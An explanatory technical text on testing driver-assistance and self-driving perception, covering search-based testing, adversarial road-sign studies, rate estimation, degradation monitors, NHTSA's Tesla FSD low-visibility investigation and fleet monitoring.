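Search-based testing uses each result to choose the next test. Suppose a simulated car stops 4 metres short of a pedestrian at dusk. The search program makes the pedestrian's clothing darker, and the car stops 3 metres short. The program keeps that change and tries others. Moving the pedestrian to the left makes no difference, but a wet road reduces the gap to 1 metre, and adding an oncoming headlight causes a collision. The program has found a failure in a handful of runs, whereas testing every combination of conditions would take millions.

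A search program that changes one factor at a time may never find a collision that requires two factors together. For example, a wet road and a headlight might together cause a collision even though neither reduces the gap alone. Developers therefore usually add random changes and start from many different scenes.

Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, describe a search tool called Foresee that starts from near misses. They tested it on self-driving research systems, but the method also applies to driver assistance. Foresee examines a simulated drive without a collision and finds the moments when another road user came close to the car or crossed its path. It ranks these moments by risk and cuts out a short clip around each of the highest-ranked ones. It then runs altered versions of each clip, replacing the nearest road user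 with a different model or changing that road user's steering. A faster car in the same place, for example, may hit the test car.

The experiments used the CARLA simulator and two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser. They started from 120 routes and left out those on which a system already failed. With ten-second clips, up to four risky moments per route and four altered versions of each clip, the searches found these numbers of collisions, averaged over three repetitions:

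| How the clips were chosen | InterFuser | Transfuser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 21 | 53 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 | 88 |
| Foresee | 94 | 28 | 122 |

Foresee found 129% more collisions than random choice and 38% more than SelfOracle, and it found them 2.5 and 1.4 times as fast, respectively. Its advantage depended heavily on the system being tested. For Transfuser, its advantage over random choice was very small by the study's measure of effect size.

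SelfOracle detects inputs unlike its training data by flagging camera images that a network trained on normal driving reconstructs badly. Its lower total is some evidence that unusual images predict collisions less well than near misses do. However, all these runs took place in one simulated town in good weather, where images probably vary too little for a fair test.

Naziri and Stocco also ran an exhaustive search for InterFuser, with a clip around every second of each drive. It took about 43 days of computing and found 233 collisions. Foresee found 40% as many with ten-second clips. With six-second clips, it found 27% as many as the corresponding exhaustive search. Failures may therefore remain even when a search finds no new ones.

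Naziri and Stocco report a 34% failure rate for InterFuser, which is 94 collisions divided by 274 risky moments. The tool ran about four altered versions of each moment, so about one run in 12 ended in a collision. Neither figure estimates how often the system would crash on a road, because the tool selected dangerous moments and then made them worse. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, since the tool could give the other vehicle any steering angle that the simulator accepts.

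Foresee's alterations mainly affect how other road users move. A tester looking for perception failures would instead vary light, clothing and obstructions, and score each test by the distance at which the system confirms the object. The usual doubts about rendered images would then apply.

### Altered signs on commercial cars

Researchers have designed printed adversarial patterns that can stop a network from detecting a road sign. The original papers reported that three methods for making these patterns worked 51.6% of the time on average against detectors other than the ones used to design them. Those detectors were academic networks running outside a car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested the three methods on four commercial cars.

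To keep the cars anonymous, the study lists five models but tested only four of them: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The team drove each car at 5 mph towards stop signs or 25 mph speed-limit signs, depending on which it could display. Every car recognised the unaltered signs in all three runs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration, two hid the sign in all three runs and the other 28 never did, an overall success rate of 6.7%. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car.

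Three runs per combination are too few to measure each precisely. A method that hides the sign half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight. The overall contrast with 51.6% is too large to be due to chance, but the two figures also measure different things, because the academic figures usually average results over individual frames, while the car tests count whether the display was correct when the driver needed it.

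Sign memory can make these measures differ greatly. The team made a sign visible to each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars retained the sign in every run. A tracker usually keeps an object for at most about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

To see the effect on the whole car, divide the approach into *m* segments, each just long enough for the system to memorise a sign. Let *x* be the probability that the network makes a given error in one segment. If segments are independent, then

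P(real sign missed) = *x*^*m*

P(false sign displayed) = 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

With *x* at 50% and five segments, the car misses a real sign in 3% of approaches but displays a false one in 97%. With the same network, memory makes misses less likely and false detections more likely. The formulas also apply to ordinary errors. For example, if the network briefly classifies a stop sign on an advertisement as real, the car may display the sign until it has passed the advertisement.

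When the team applied a version of the first formula to measured results from six academic detectors, the average success rate for hiding a stop sign fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. One of the three methods, tested against the detector it was designed for, had a success rate of 47.5% by frame and 5.2% by approach. A tester who read 47.5% as the share of approaches with a missed sign would overestimate the danger about ninefold.

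A pattern on a sign, like branches in front of it, can affect the network throughout the approach, so the segments may not be independent. The two combinations that succeeded in every run may be examples of this.

The car tests are weak evidence that memory helped the cars recognise altered signs. The one car without memory resisted every alteration, while the car fooled by two alterations had memory. Differences between the manufacturers' networks may explain more of the result than memory does. The low speed probably also helped. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the network misses the sign in 80% of one-second segments, the chance of missing it throughout the approach is less than 1% at 5 mph and about 44% at 30 mph, according to the formula.

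A score for the network cannot replace a test of the whole car, because it can understate or overstate how well the car performs. A car that remembers earlier frames can perform well on real signs even if its network scores poorly on single frames, and it can frequently report false signs even if its network scores well.

### From a failure to a rate

As with listed scenarios, a tester can calculate the rate of a failure found by any of these methods by multiplying the chance of a miss in the condition where it occurs by that condition's share of real encounters.

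Suppose a search finds that a system has trouble detecting pedestrians wearing reflective strips. In 1,000 fresh tests of that condition, the system misses the pedestrian 50 times. If 0.1% of encounters with pedestrians involve reflective strips, the condition adds 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 misses per encounter, or one per 20,000 encounters. If the system otherwise misses one pedestrian in 10,000, that 0.1% of encounters accounts for a third of all its misses.

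The 1,000 tests must be new, because the cases found in the search were selected for being difficult. They must also vary as real encounters do, with ordinary distances, speeds and lighting. If the tester repeated only the worst case from the search, the miss rate might be 80%, and the estimate would be 16 times too high.

How often an edge case occurs is usually a larger source of uncertainty than the number of tests. With 50 misses in 1,000 tests, chance alone leaves a range of about one miss in 15,000 to one in 26,000 encounters. If the tester knows only that between 0.02% and 0.5% of pedestrians wear strips, the range widens to one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. Spending a day counting how many pedestrians wear strips would then improve the estimate more than running another 1,000 track tests.

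This calculation also shows why an edge case should not have to be rare by definition. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 200 at night involves strips and a car misses all of them, while one vehicle encounter in 10 million involves an overturned lorry and the car misses half. The strips then cause one miss in 200 pedestrian encounters at night, and the lorries cause one in 20 million vehicle encounters. A collision with a lorry at motorway speed may be more severe, but if night-time pedestrian encounters and vehicle encounters are equally common, it would have to be 100,000 times as bad to matter equally.

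This calculation does not work well for stickers designed to deceive a car, because their frequency depends on what people decide to do and could rise suddenly if a method became popular. A survey of signs can measure how often ordinary stickers and graffiti appear.

### Importance sampling

The same reasoning works when a tester varies many conditions at once. In importance sampling, the tester makes difficult conditions more common in the test than on the road, then gives each result a weight to correct for this:

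estimated miss rate = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*/*q*) × miss

Here *n* is the number of tests, *p* is the probability of the tested condition on the road, *q* is its probability in the test, and "miss" is 1 if the system missed the object and 0 otherwise. The traffic simulation used to test Autoware worked on this principle.

Suppose half of 2,000 tests involve reflective strips, which occur in 0.1% of real encounters. Each test with strips has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary test has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the system has 50 misses in the tests with strips and none in the others, the estimated miss rate is 50 × 0.002/2,000, or one in 20,000 encounters. Collecting 50 such misses in ordinary driving would take about a million encounters.

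A single miss in the ordinary tests would add 1.998/2,000, or about one miss in 1,000 encounters, to the estimate. That is 20 times the contribution from the strips. Even with no misses, 1,000 ordinary tests can rule out only miss rates above 0.3%. Importance sampling therefore saves a great deal of testing only when nearly all the failures occur in the conditions the tester made more common. Otherwise, the tester still needs many ordinary encounters, perhaps from recorded driving.

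A wrong exposure estimate directly affects the result. If strips really occur in 0.5% of encounters, the true contribution is one miss in 4,000, but the calculation gives one in 20,000. Ten times as many tests would give a narrower interval around the same wrong number.

Errors in the estimated frequency of each factor can multiply when the factors are combined. If a tester underestimates five independent factors by a third each, the true frequency of the combination is about 7.6 times the estimate. Treating related factors as if they were independent can also produce an underestimate. If 10% of encounters are in rain and 20% are in darkness, multiplying gives 2% for rain in darkness, but the correct figure is 5% if half of the rainy encounters are at night. Testers should therefore count combinations in recorded driving where they can, and publish estimates for a range of plausible exposures.

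If a condition never appears in the tests, the estimate leaves out any failures that occur in it, and weighting the test results cannot correct for this. Estimating how often new types of encounter will appear requires road data, such as the number of types seen only once.

### Fixing the cases that testers find

Manufacturers commonly improve a system by finding failures, adding similar examples to the training data and testing again. Even many rounds of this may not make the system reliable, because rare kinds of failure may be too numerous to fix one at a time. Electrek also raised this long-tail objection against the fleet-mileage argument.

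Fixing individual kinds of failure can improve a system substantially at first and very little later. Suppose a system has ten common kinds of failure, each occurring once in 100,000 encounters, and 10,000 rare kinds, each occurring once in 100 million. Each group causes one failure in 10,000 encounters. Fixing the ten common kinds halves the total failure rate, but fixing ten of the rare kinds after that reduces the remaining rate by only 0.1%.

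Fixing failures in night-time braking still seems to bring large gains, so the long tail of rare cases is a poor reason to leave them unfixed. In Carey's account of the AAA tests, cars avoided no collisions with pedestrians at night in 2019 and 60% in 2025. IIHS reports that pedestrian emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, where a reliable system could prevent many more.

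The objection is stronger against a claim that no serious weaknesses remain. The 10,000 rare failures would be very hard to find and hopeless to fix one by one. A manufacturer would have to show that its repairs generalise, so that training on one kind of unusual clothing also helps with others. It can test this by keeping some variants out of training. If misses fall from 50 to 5 per 1,000 for the strip patterns in training, but only from 50 to 40 for those kept out, the network has learned little beyond the examples.

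Each repair can also create new failures, so the manufacturer has to repeat the old tests. A lower threshold for detecting people in reflective clothing might make the car brake for traffic cones, which often have reflective bands too. This unnecessary braking could easily do more harm than the repair prevents if the car passes 1,000 cones for every road worker.

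## Detecting when the system cannot see

Degradation detection software estimates whether a car's sensors can still see well enough and warns the driver if they cannot. If fog hides a stopped lorry from the cameras, for example, the driver may still be able to prevent a crash, but only after realising that the system can no longer help. Without a timely warning, the driver may think the system is still working and not know to take over.

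This difference can matter more than the number of misses. Suppose system A misses one obstacle in 1,000 and never warns, while system B misses two in 1,000 but gives a timely warning for 90% of them. If drivers catch 90% of misses without a warning and 99% with one, A and its driver miss one obstacle in 10,000. B and its driver miss only about one in 26,000, even though B's perception is worse. However, B's drivers may come to assume that the road is clear when there is no warning. If they then catch only half of the misses without a warning, B and its driver miss about one in 8,500, which is worse than A and its driver.

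### Sensor, image and output

A monitor can estimate the condition of the sensor, how unfamiliar the image is compared with the training data, or how likely the perception system's output is to be wrong. The driver needs to know about wrong outputs, but these are the hardest to recognise, because the car has no list of correct answers while it is driving. The other two are only rough substitutes:

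| Situation | Sensor | Image | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin fog, car 10 metres ahead | impaired | familiar | correct |
| Carnival float in daylight | fine | unfamiliar | correct, if the system reports any large object |
| Pedestrian in reflective strips at night | fine | fairly familiar | some cars miss the pedestrian |
| Stopped car in front of a low sun | dazzled | familiar | car missed |

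A monitor that checks only the sensor would give a needless alarm in the thin fog and no alarm for the pedestrian. One that checks only for unfamiliar images would give a needless alarm for the carnival float and might miss the danger from the low sun.

### Methods of monitoring

The simplest monitors measure image quality. Fog lowers the contrast, low sun drives many pixels to their maximum value, and mud leaves a blurred patch that stays in place while the road moves past. Engineers can set limits for these measurements by hand, or train a network on images that people have labelled as clear or degraded. Either kind of monitor can mistake a plain scene for a degraded image, since a snow-covered field under a grey sky has little contrast even through a clean lens. The labels can also be misleading, because an image that looks foggy to a person may be easy for the detector, and vice versa.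 Engineers can get better labels by looking back at what the detector missed. If it first reported a parked car at 30 metres, although the car had been in view since 130 metres, they can label the frames in between as degraded.

Engineers can measure how unfamiliar an image is with a tool such as SelfOracle, which raises an alarm when a network trained on normal driving rebuilds the image badly. This method could miss dense fog, because a nearly uniform grey image has so little detail that the network may rebuild it almost perfectly.

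Other monitors use the detector's own uncertainty. A score near 0.5 suggests doubt, but a single network can also be confidently wrong, so engineers sometimes train several networks and compare their scores. Suppose three networks score a possible stop sign at 0.9 and two score it at 0.1. The average is 0.58, the same as if all five had given 0.58. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, distinguishes these cases:

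*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

disagreement = entropy of the average score − average entropy of the scores

The disagreement is 0.98 − 0.47 = 0.51 bits for the divided networks and zero for five networks that all give 0.58. High disagreement usually means that the training data were not enough to determine the answer, whereas similar uncertainty across the networks suggests that the image itself is ambiguous.

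Five networks need about five times as much computing as one, and they can still fail together, as the five detectors in the NIST study did when a person partly hid the stop sign. A more basic problem is that a detector normally scores only the boxes it draws. If it draws no box around the lorry in the fog, it produces no score that could show uncertainty. To warn of missed objects, a monitor has to estimate uncertainty for each region of the image or for the whole scene.

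Consistency checks assume that vehicles do not suddenly vanish. If the tracker has followed a car 40 metres ahead for several seconds and then loses it, with no exit nearby and nothing blocking the view, the camera has probably lost sight of it. This check cannot catch objects that the system never detected, but a second source of information can. Radar may return an echo where the camera detects only empty road, or a map may show a stop sign that the camera misses. One missing sign may only mean that the map is out of date, but five in a row suggest a dirty windscreen.

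### Calibration

Like a detector's scores, a monitor's scores are probabilities only if they are calibrated, that is, if they match the share of outputs that are correct. Testers usually group outputs with similar scores and calculate the expected calibration error:

error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |share correct − average score|

Here *n* is the number of outputs in a group and *N* is the total. A low error can hide poor calibration in rare conditions. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 to 9,800 boxes in clear weather, of which 90.6% are correct, and to 200 boxes in fog, of which 60% are correct. Overall, 90% are correct and the error is zero, but the scores in fog are 30 percentage points too high. Testers should therefore check calibration separately for each condition in which they expect the monitor to work.

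Engineers often correct overconfident scores by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output *z* by a constant *T*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

With a raw output of 4, the score is 0.98 if the temperature *T* is 1 and 0.88 if *T* is 2. Engineers choose *T* using labelled images kept out of training, and a value that works on clear days may not work in fog. Temperature scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it cannot improve how well the monitor separates correct outputs from wrong ones. A detector that gives every box a score of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help identify the wrong boxes.

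### False alarms and the base rate

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose a car's vision is degraded in one minute of every 1,000. The monitor gives an alarm in 95% of degraded minutes and in 1% of clear ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it gives 95 real alarms in the 100 degraded minutes and 999 false alarms in the other 99,900. Only 95 of 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. In general,

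share of alarms that are real = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the share of minutes with degraded vision, *c* is the share of those minutes that the monitor catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate in clear minutes.

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms, if 1 minute in 1,000 is degraded | Real alarms, if 1 minute in 20 is degraded |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 99.8% |

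Catching every degraded minute would barely change the 9%, so engineers would have to reduce false alarms to improve it. The figure also depends on where people drive, so the same monitor could be useful in a foggy valley but a nuisance in a dry city.

Someone who drives an hour a day would get about 18 false alarms a month from this monitor and fewer than two real ones. People tend to respond less often and more slowly to an alarm that is usually false, an effect known as alarm fatigue. If a monitor catches 95% of degraded minutes but drivers respond to only half its alarms, they respond in about 48% of degraded minutes. If a less sensitive monitor catches 80% but gives so few false alarms that drivers respond to 90% of its alarms, they respond in 72%.

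The monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting until the image has been poor for some time, but this also delays real alarms. Alternatively, it can use two thresholds. At the lower one, the car slows a little and leaves a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, which does little harm if the alarm is false. The car sounds a chime only at the higher threshold.

### The time a driver needs

At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres a second. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 109 metres to stop. If the monitor waits for two seconds of poor images before warning the driver, the car covers another 60 metres. The driver can therefore stop in time only if the view starts to deteriorate at least 169 metres before the obstacle. For a distracted driver who needs five seconds to react, the distance is about 274 metres.

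A warning one second before a crash is too late to prevent it, so testers should count it as a miss. Counting any warning before the crash as a success would make the monitor look much better than it is.

The monitor also has to be more sensitive at higher speeds. If fog prevents the system from detecting a stopped car until it is 40 metres away, the attentive driver in this example can stop in time from about 55 km/h but not from 108 km/h. A fixed limit on image quality would therefore be too strict in town or too lenient on a motorway.

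Drivers need a warning even when they can see that it is foggy, because they cannot tell how far away the network can still detect objects. The sun can also dazzle a camera behind the top of the windscreen while the sun visor shades the driver.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA has been investigating this kind of monitor in Tesla's FSD since 17 October 2024, when it opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

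NHTSA has since changed its definition of the alleged defect. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined it as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. The July 2026 letter defined it as a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under the newer definition, the alleged defect is the lack of a proper warning about poor vision in glare, not the poor vision itself. The agency also now counts a crash only if FSD was on at some point in the 15 seconds before it, rather than the 30 seconds before it, so a crash 20 seconds after the driver took over would no longer count.

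NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. This is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, as Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) explains. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The number of cars under investigation rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

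The closing summary of NHTSA's preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD did not detect the degraded state or gave no alert in time. According to the summary, in "each of these crashes" FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. That phrase seems to refer to the additional crashes, and the summary does not make clear how many of them are among the nine.

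The choice of monitor depends on whether the system lost a vehicle or never detected it. A consistency check over time might have flagged a lost vehicle, but flagging one that the cameras never detected would have required an image-quality check or another sensor.

These statements are NHTSA's account of particular crashes. The agency has not found that FSD has a defect, and says only that the data "raise concerns". The opening summary of its engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), applies these concerns to both the monitor Tesla first deployed and the updated version. However, NHTSA says it does not know when Tesla deployed the update or which cars have it. The agency plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related, which would be especially informative if the cars had the updated monitor.

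### Three of the nine

Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. According to the agency's summary, Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. It might not have prevented them, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls three out of nine "a failing grade", but the nine crashes are not an ordinary test, because NHTSA selected them for the warning's apparent failure. If the old monitor gave a timely warning in 90% of dangerous situations and the update fixes a third of the failures, the new monitor succeeds in about 93%. If the old one succeeded in only 40%, the new one succeeds in 60%. Both figures assume the update does not break anything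 that worked before.

The sample is also very small, at nine crashes. Even if these were a random selection of the old monitor's failures, the update might affect anywhere from about 7% to 70% of all such failures. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that may have hidden further crashes. Still, its analysis suggests that the update would not have helped in most of the known crashes.

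### Cameras alone

IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* called Tesla's switch to cameras alone controversial because a single type of sensor provides no redundancy. After the switch, the car can also no longer use radar to check whether its cameras have stopped detecting things.

Elon Musk's main argument is that a second sensor can do more harm than good. In a 2021 post quoted in *Tesla All In for Computer Vision*, he asked, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" In private messages that Electrek published, he wrote that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with ordinary radar, because radar now added more noise than information. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone but said no such radar existed, and Electrek's editor replied that it did.

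The argument is sound for clear weather. Suppose there is an obstacle on one stretch of road in 1,000. Radar detects 95% of obstacles and falsely reports one on 1% of empty stretches, while the camera misses one obstacle in 1,000. If only the radar reports an obstacle, the chance that it is real is about one in 10,000, so a car that braked for every such report would almost always brake unnecessarily. In dense fog, the camera might miss half of all obstacles. The chance that a radar-only report is real is then about one in 22, which is high enough to justify slowing down.

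Which sensor to believe therefore depends on how well the camera can see at that moment. A car with a good monitor could ignore most radar-only reports on a clear day and take them seriously in fog. This assumes that fog does not affect radar, which is roughly true. Fog does scatter lidar's laser light, so lidar is less suitable as a check, although Jalopnik says that fog does not affect it either.

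Musk has also argued that cameras should be enough because people drive with their eyes. This is a good reason to think that cameras can support ordinary driving, but careful drivers also notice when they cannot see, and slow down. A camera-only car has to do the same, so the monitor that detects when it cannot see is more important than in a car with radar.

According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This could preserve detail in very bright areas, but it could not restore light that dust or fog has blocked. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and for its assessment of whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash.

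The agency also wants the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting situations that cameras miss. That is possible, but the document is not public, and its title does not show which situations it covers or how often radar helped.

### The data NHTSA requested

Several of the technical requests in the July 2026 letter would make it possible to calculate how well the monitor works:

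| Requested data | Possible calculation |
|---|---|
| Maximum detection and classification distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | The highest speed at which the car or driver could still stop in time |
| Times from when an obscurity comes into view to its recognition, the alert and disengagement | The distance left for the driver to respond |
| Sizes of the training, validation and test sets, with the number of examples of fog, glare and dust | How precisely Tesla can know the monitor's miss rate in each condition |
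| Counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses, with the alarm threshold | The share of degraded cases caught and the false-alarm rate |

NHTSA requested the dataset sizes and error counts for two versions of the monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". A fair comparison of the two versions would require error counts from the same test images.

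The number of examples matters because a monitor could catch all 30 dust scenes in a test set and still miss up to 10% of dust scenes in general. The error counts could also mislead if degraded images are more common in the test than on the road. If half the test images are degraded, and a monitor catches 95% of them and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest, 99% of its alarms in the test are real. On a road where vision is degraded for one minute in 1,000, only 9% of its alarms would be real. To convert the test result into a figure for ordinary driving, NHTSA would also need to know how often drivers encounter these conditions.

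NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requests any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to respond. Too many false alarms would be an understandable reason, but the change also makes real warnings easier to overlook, especially for drivers who are looking away and most need the sound. The agency separately asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether those changes led to more misses.

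### Tesla's answers and version 15

Tesla's answers on detection distance, alert timing, error counts and the softened alert were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight other requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and false braking. None of the answers appears to be public. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as under way.

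Tesla has a history of keeping such data private. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response confidential permanently. The company argued that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that others could use them to smear the brand. The first concern is reasonable for algorithms and training images. It is less convincing for a table of error counts, which would help owners judge the warning but would be of little use to a rival trying to build one.

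Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD on 21 November 2026, with a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into features. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), also describe driver monitoring as less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles. If drivers look away more at those speeds, they will need earlier warnings. Error counts for a monitor built around the old encoder may no longer apply, since the new network may fail in different conditions.

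Tesla says the encoder improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that the company has not defined a critical intervention or the baseline. A real improvement of that size would make a larger share of the monitor's alarms false. If vision were inadequate in only one minute in 25,000 instead of one in 1,000, and the monitor still gave false alarms in 1% of the other minutes, only about one alarm in 260 would be real.

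## Monitoring failures across a fleet

If a million customers each pass ten stop signs a day, their cars encounter as many signs in one day as 100 test cars, each passing 200 signs a day, would in 500 days. Fleet monitoring, the collection of evidence of failures from customers' cars in use, can therefore find misses that no test programme would reach. But a customer's car has no list of the signs it should have detected, so it cannot count its own misses, and the manufacturer has to infer them from other events.

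### One missed sign, from the car to the update

Suppose a car with a Level 2 function approaches a stop sign half-hidden by branches. The system does not report the sign, and the driver brakes. Manufacturers handle such cases differently, but the main steps are similar. The figures here are illustrative.

The car's computer keeps the last 30 seconds of video in memory, overwriting older footage. A trigger is a small program that saves the video when some condition holds, for example when the driver stops at a junction where the map shows a stop sign but the system has reported none. The car cannot upload all its video. If each of eight cameras produces 5 megabits of compressed video a second, an hour of driving fills 18 gigabytes, whereas a 30-second clip takes 150 megabytes. The clip is much more useful if the car also uploads the system's outputs and software version, because engineers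 can then check whether the network, the tracker or the map was at fault.

A person labels the sign in the clip. Later frames make this easier, since a patch of red behind leaves at 60 metres is obviously a stop sign at 10 metres. Software can then copy the label to the earlier frames.

One clip is too little to retrain a network, so engineers look for similar cases. They can use a network that converts each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar numbers, and pick the stored images closest to the failure. They can also send the fleet a new trigger that saves any roadside object with a stop-sign score between 0.1 and 0.5. If this yields 4,000 clips and half of them show tail lights or advertisements, the other 2,000 are still useful, and the wrong ones can help train the network not to report such objects as stop signs. Engineers should keep some clips for testing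 and split the clips by location, so that no sign appears in both the training and test sets. Otherwise the network can pass the test by recognizing surroundings it saw in training, such as a particular hedge.

### Regression tests

After retraining, engineers run the old and new versions on the same recordings to look for regressions, meaning cases that the old version handled and the new one does not. Suppose they use 10,000 encounters with stop signs:

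| | New version detects the sign | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detects the sign | 9,875 | 25 |
| Old version misses it | 45 | 55 |

The update fixed 45 misses and created 25 new ones, reducing the total from 100 to 80. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since two equally good versions would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. But if 20 of the new misses are signs in snow, the update has made the car worse for anyone who drives in winter.

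A manufacturer can guard against this by setting a separate limit for each condition. But with 200 conditions and the usual 5% significance level, about ten will appear worse by chance even if nothing has changed, so engineers need fresh recordings to recheck the ones that fail. They also need to renew the test set periodically to avoid tuning the network to it.

The number of regressions a company reports also depends on how it defines them. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla whether its definition has changed and requests any comparisons between versions. If a company first counted every new miss and later counted only those likely to cause a crash, its count would fall even if the software had not improved. For each relevant update, the agency also asks for the expected and actual reductions in crash rate. Comparing the two would show how well Tesla's pre-release tests predict results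 on the road.

### Shadow mode and staged release

Shadow mode means running software in a customer's car without letting it control anything. A new network receives the same camera images as the old one, and the car saves a clip when the two disagree or when the new version would have driven on and the driver stopped. This lets engineers find many of a new version's errors before those errors can hurt anyone, provided the car's computer has enough capacity to run both versions.

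Comparing a new software version with the current one on recorded drives works better for perception than for control. Whether the new network detects a sign in a given image does not depend on which version was driving. But if the new version would have braked a second earlier, the car would have been in a different position, and the rest of the recording does not show the situation it would have faced. Drivers are also an imperfect standard, because the software may be right when it disagrees with someone who rolls through a stop sign. Comparing the two versions also cannot expose an error they share, such as missing the same sign.

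A staged release first lets the new version control a small part of the fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 50 kilometres a day with it. If a fault appears once in 100,000 kilometres, these cars have a 95% chance of encountering it within six days. For a fault that appears once in 100 million kilometres, they would need about 16 years to have the same chance. A million cars would need only six days, so very rare faults will usually appear only after nearly everyone has the update.

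Engineers then check whether the original failure has become less frequent. If the update went out in October, fewer signs may be hidden by December because the branches have lost their leaves. Engineers can separate this effect from the update's by choosing at random which cars get the update first, since cars with and without it then drive past the same trees in the same weeks.

### Signals, and the misses they leave out

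The process starts only if something draws attention to the miss. Each of the usual signals has its own gaps:

| Signal | Misses it can reveal | Misses it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Driver takes over | Those the driver notices and corrects | Those the driver overlooks or considers harmless |
| Hard braking | Those the driver notices late | Those the driver corrects gently, and those nobody notices |
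| Disagreement between sensors or software versions | Those that only one of them makes | Those they share |
| Crash | Those that end in an impact | Nearly all the others |
| Complaint | Those that annoy or frighten the driver | Those the driver overlooks, forgets or blames on something else |

Takeovers are usually the most plentiful signal for a Level 2 function, but many have nothing to do with perception. Drivers also take over to catch an exit, to overtake or because they are impatient. Engineers can label a random sample of takeovers to find out what share followed a miss, but the number that follow misses also depends on how closely drivers watch. If a system makes 100 dangerous misses every month, and drivers correct 80 of them at first but only 60 a year later because they have come to trust it, these takeovers fall by a quarter even though the system has not improved. Warnings and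 emergency braking produce no takeovers, because the driver is already driving.

The number of crashes an investigator finds can depend heavily on which sources they check. The closing summary of the first stage of NHTSA's low-visibility investigation lists nine crashes, with two identified through information from the manufacturer, seven through mandatory crash reports or the media, and none through complaints to NHTSA.

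Some misses leave no trace in any of these channels. Suppose the system misses a partly hidden stop sign at an empty junction while the driver is looking at the navigation screen. Nobody brakes, no disagreement is recorded, and no crash or complaint follows. Other cars' reports may still reveal the miss. If 50 cars pass the junction and 45 report a stop sign, the other five probably missed it. This comparison works for objects that stay in place but not for pedestrians, and it fails if the sign is so overgrown that every car misses it.

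### Estimating how many failures nobody found

Capture-recapture, a method from wildlife biology, estimates the number of unseen failures from the overlap between two channels. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later counts the marked fish in a second catch. If few of that catch are marked, the lake must contain many more fish than the biologist first caught.

Suppose takeovers reveal 60 separate failures in a month, complaints reveal 40, and 12 failures appear in both lists. Takeovers found 12 of the 40 failures that drivers complained about, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all failures, the total must be 60/0.3 = 200. In general,

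total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

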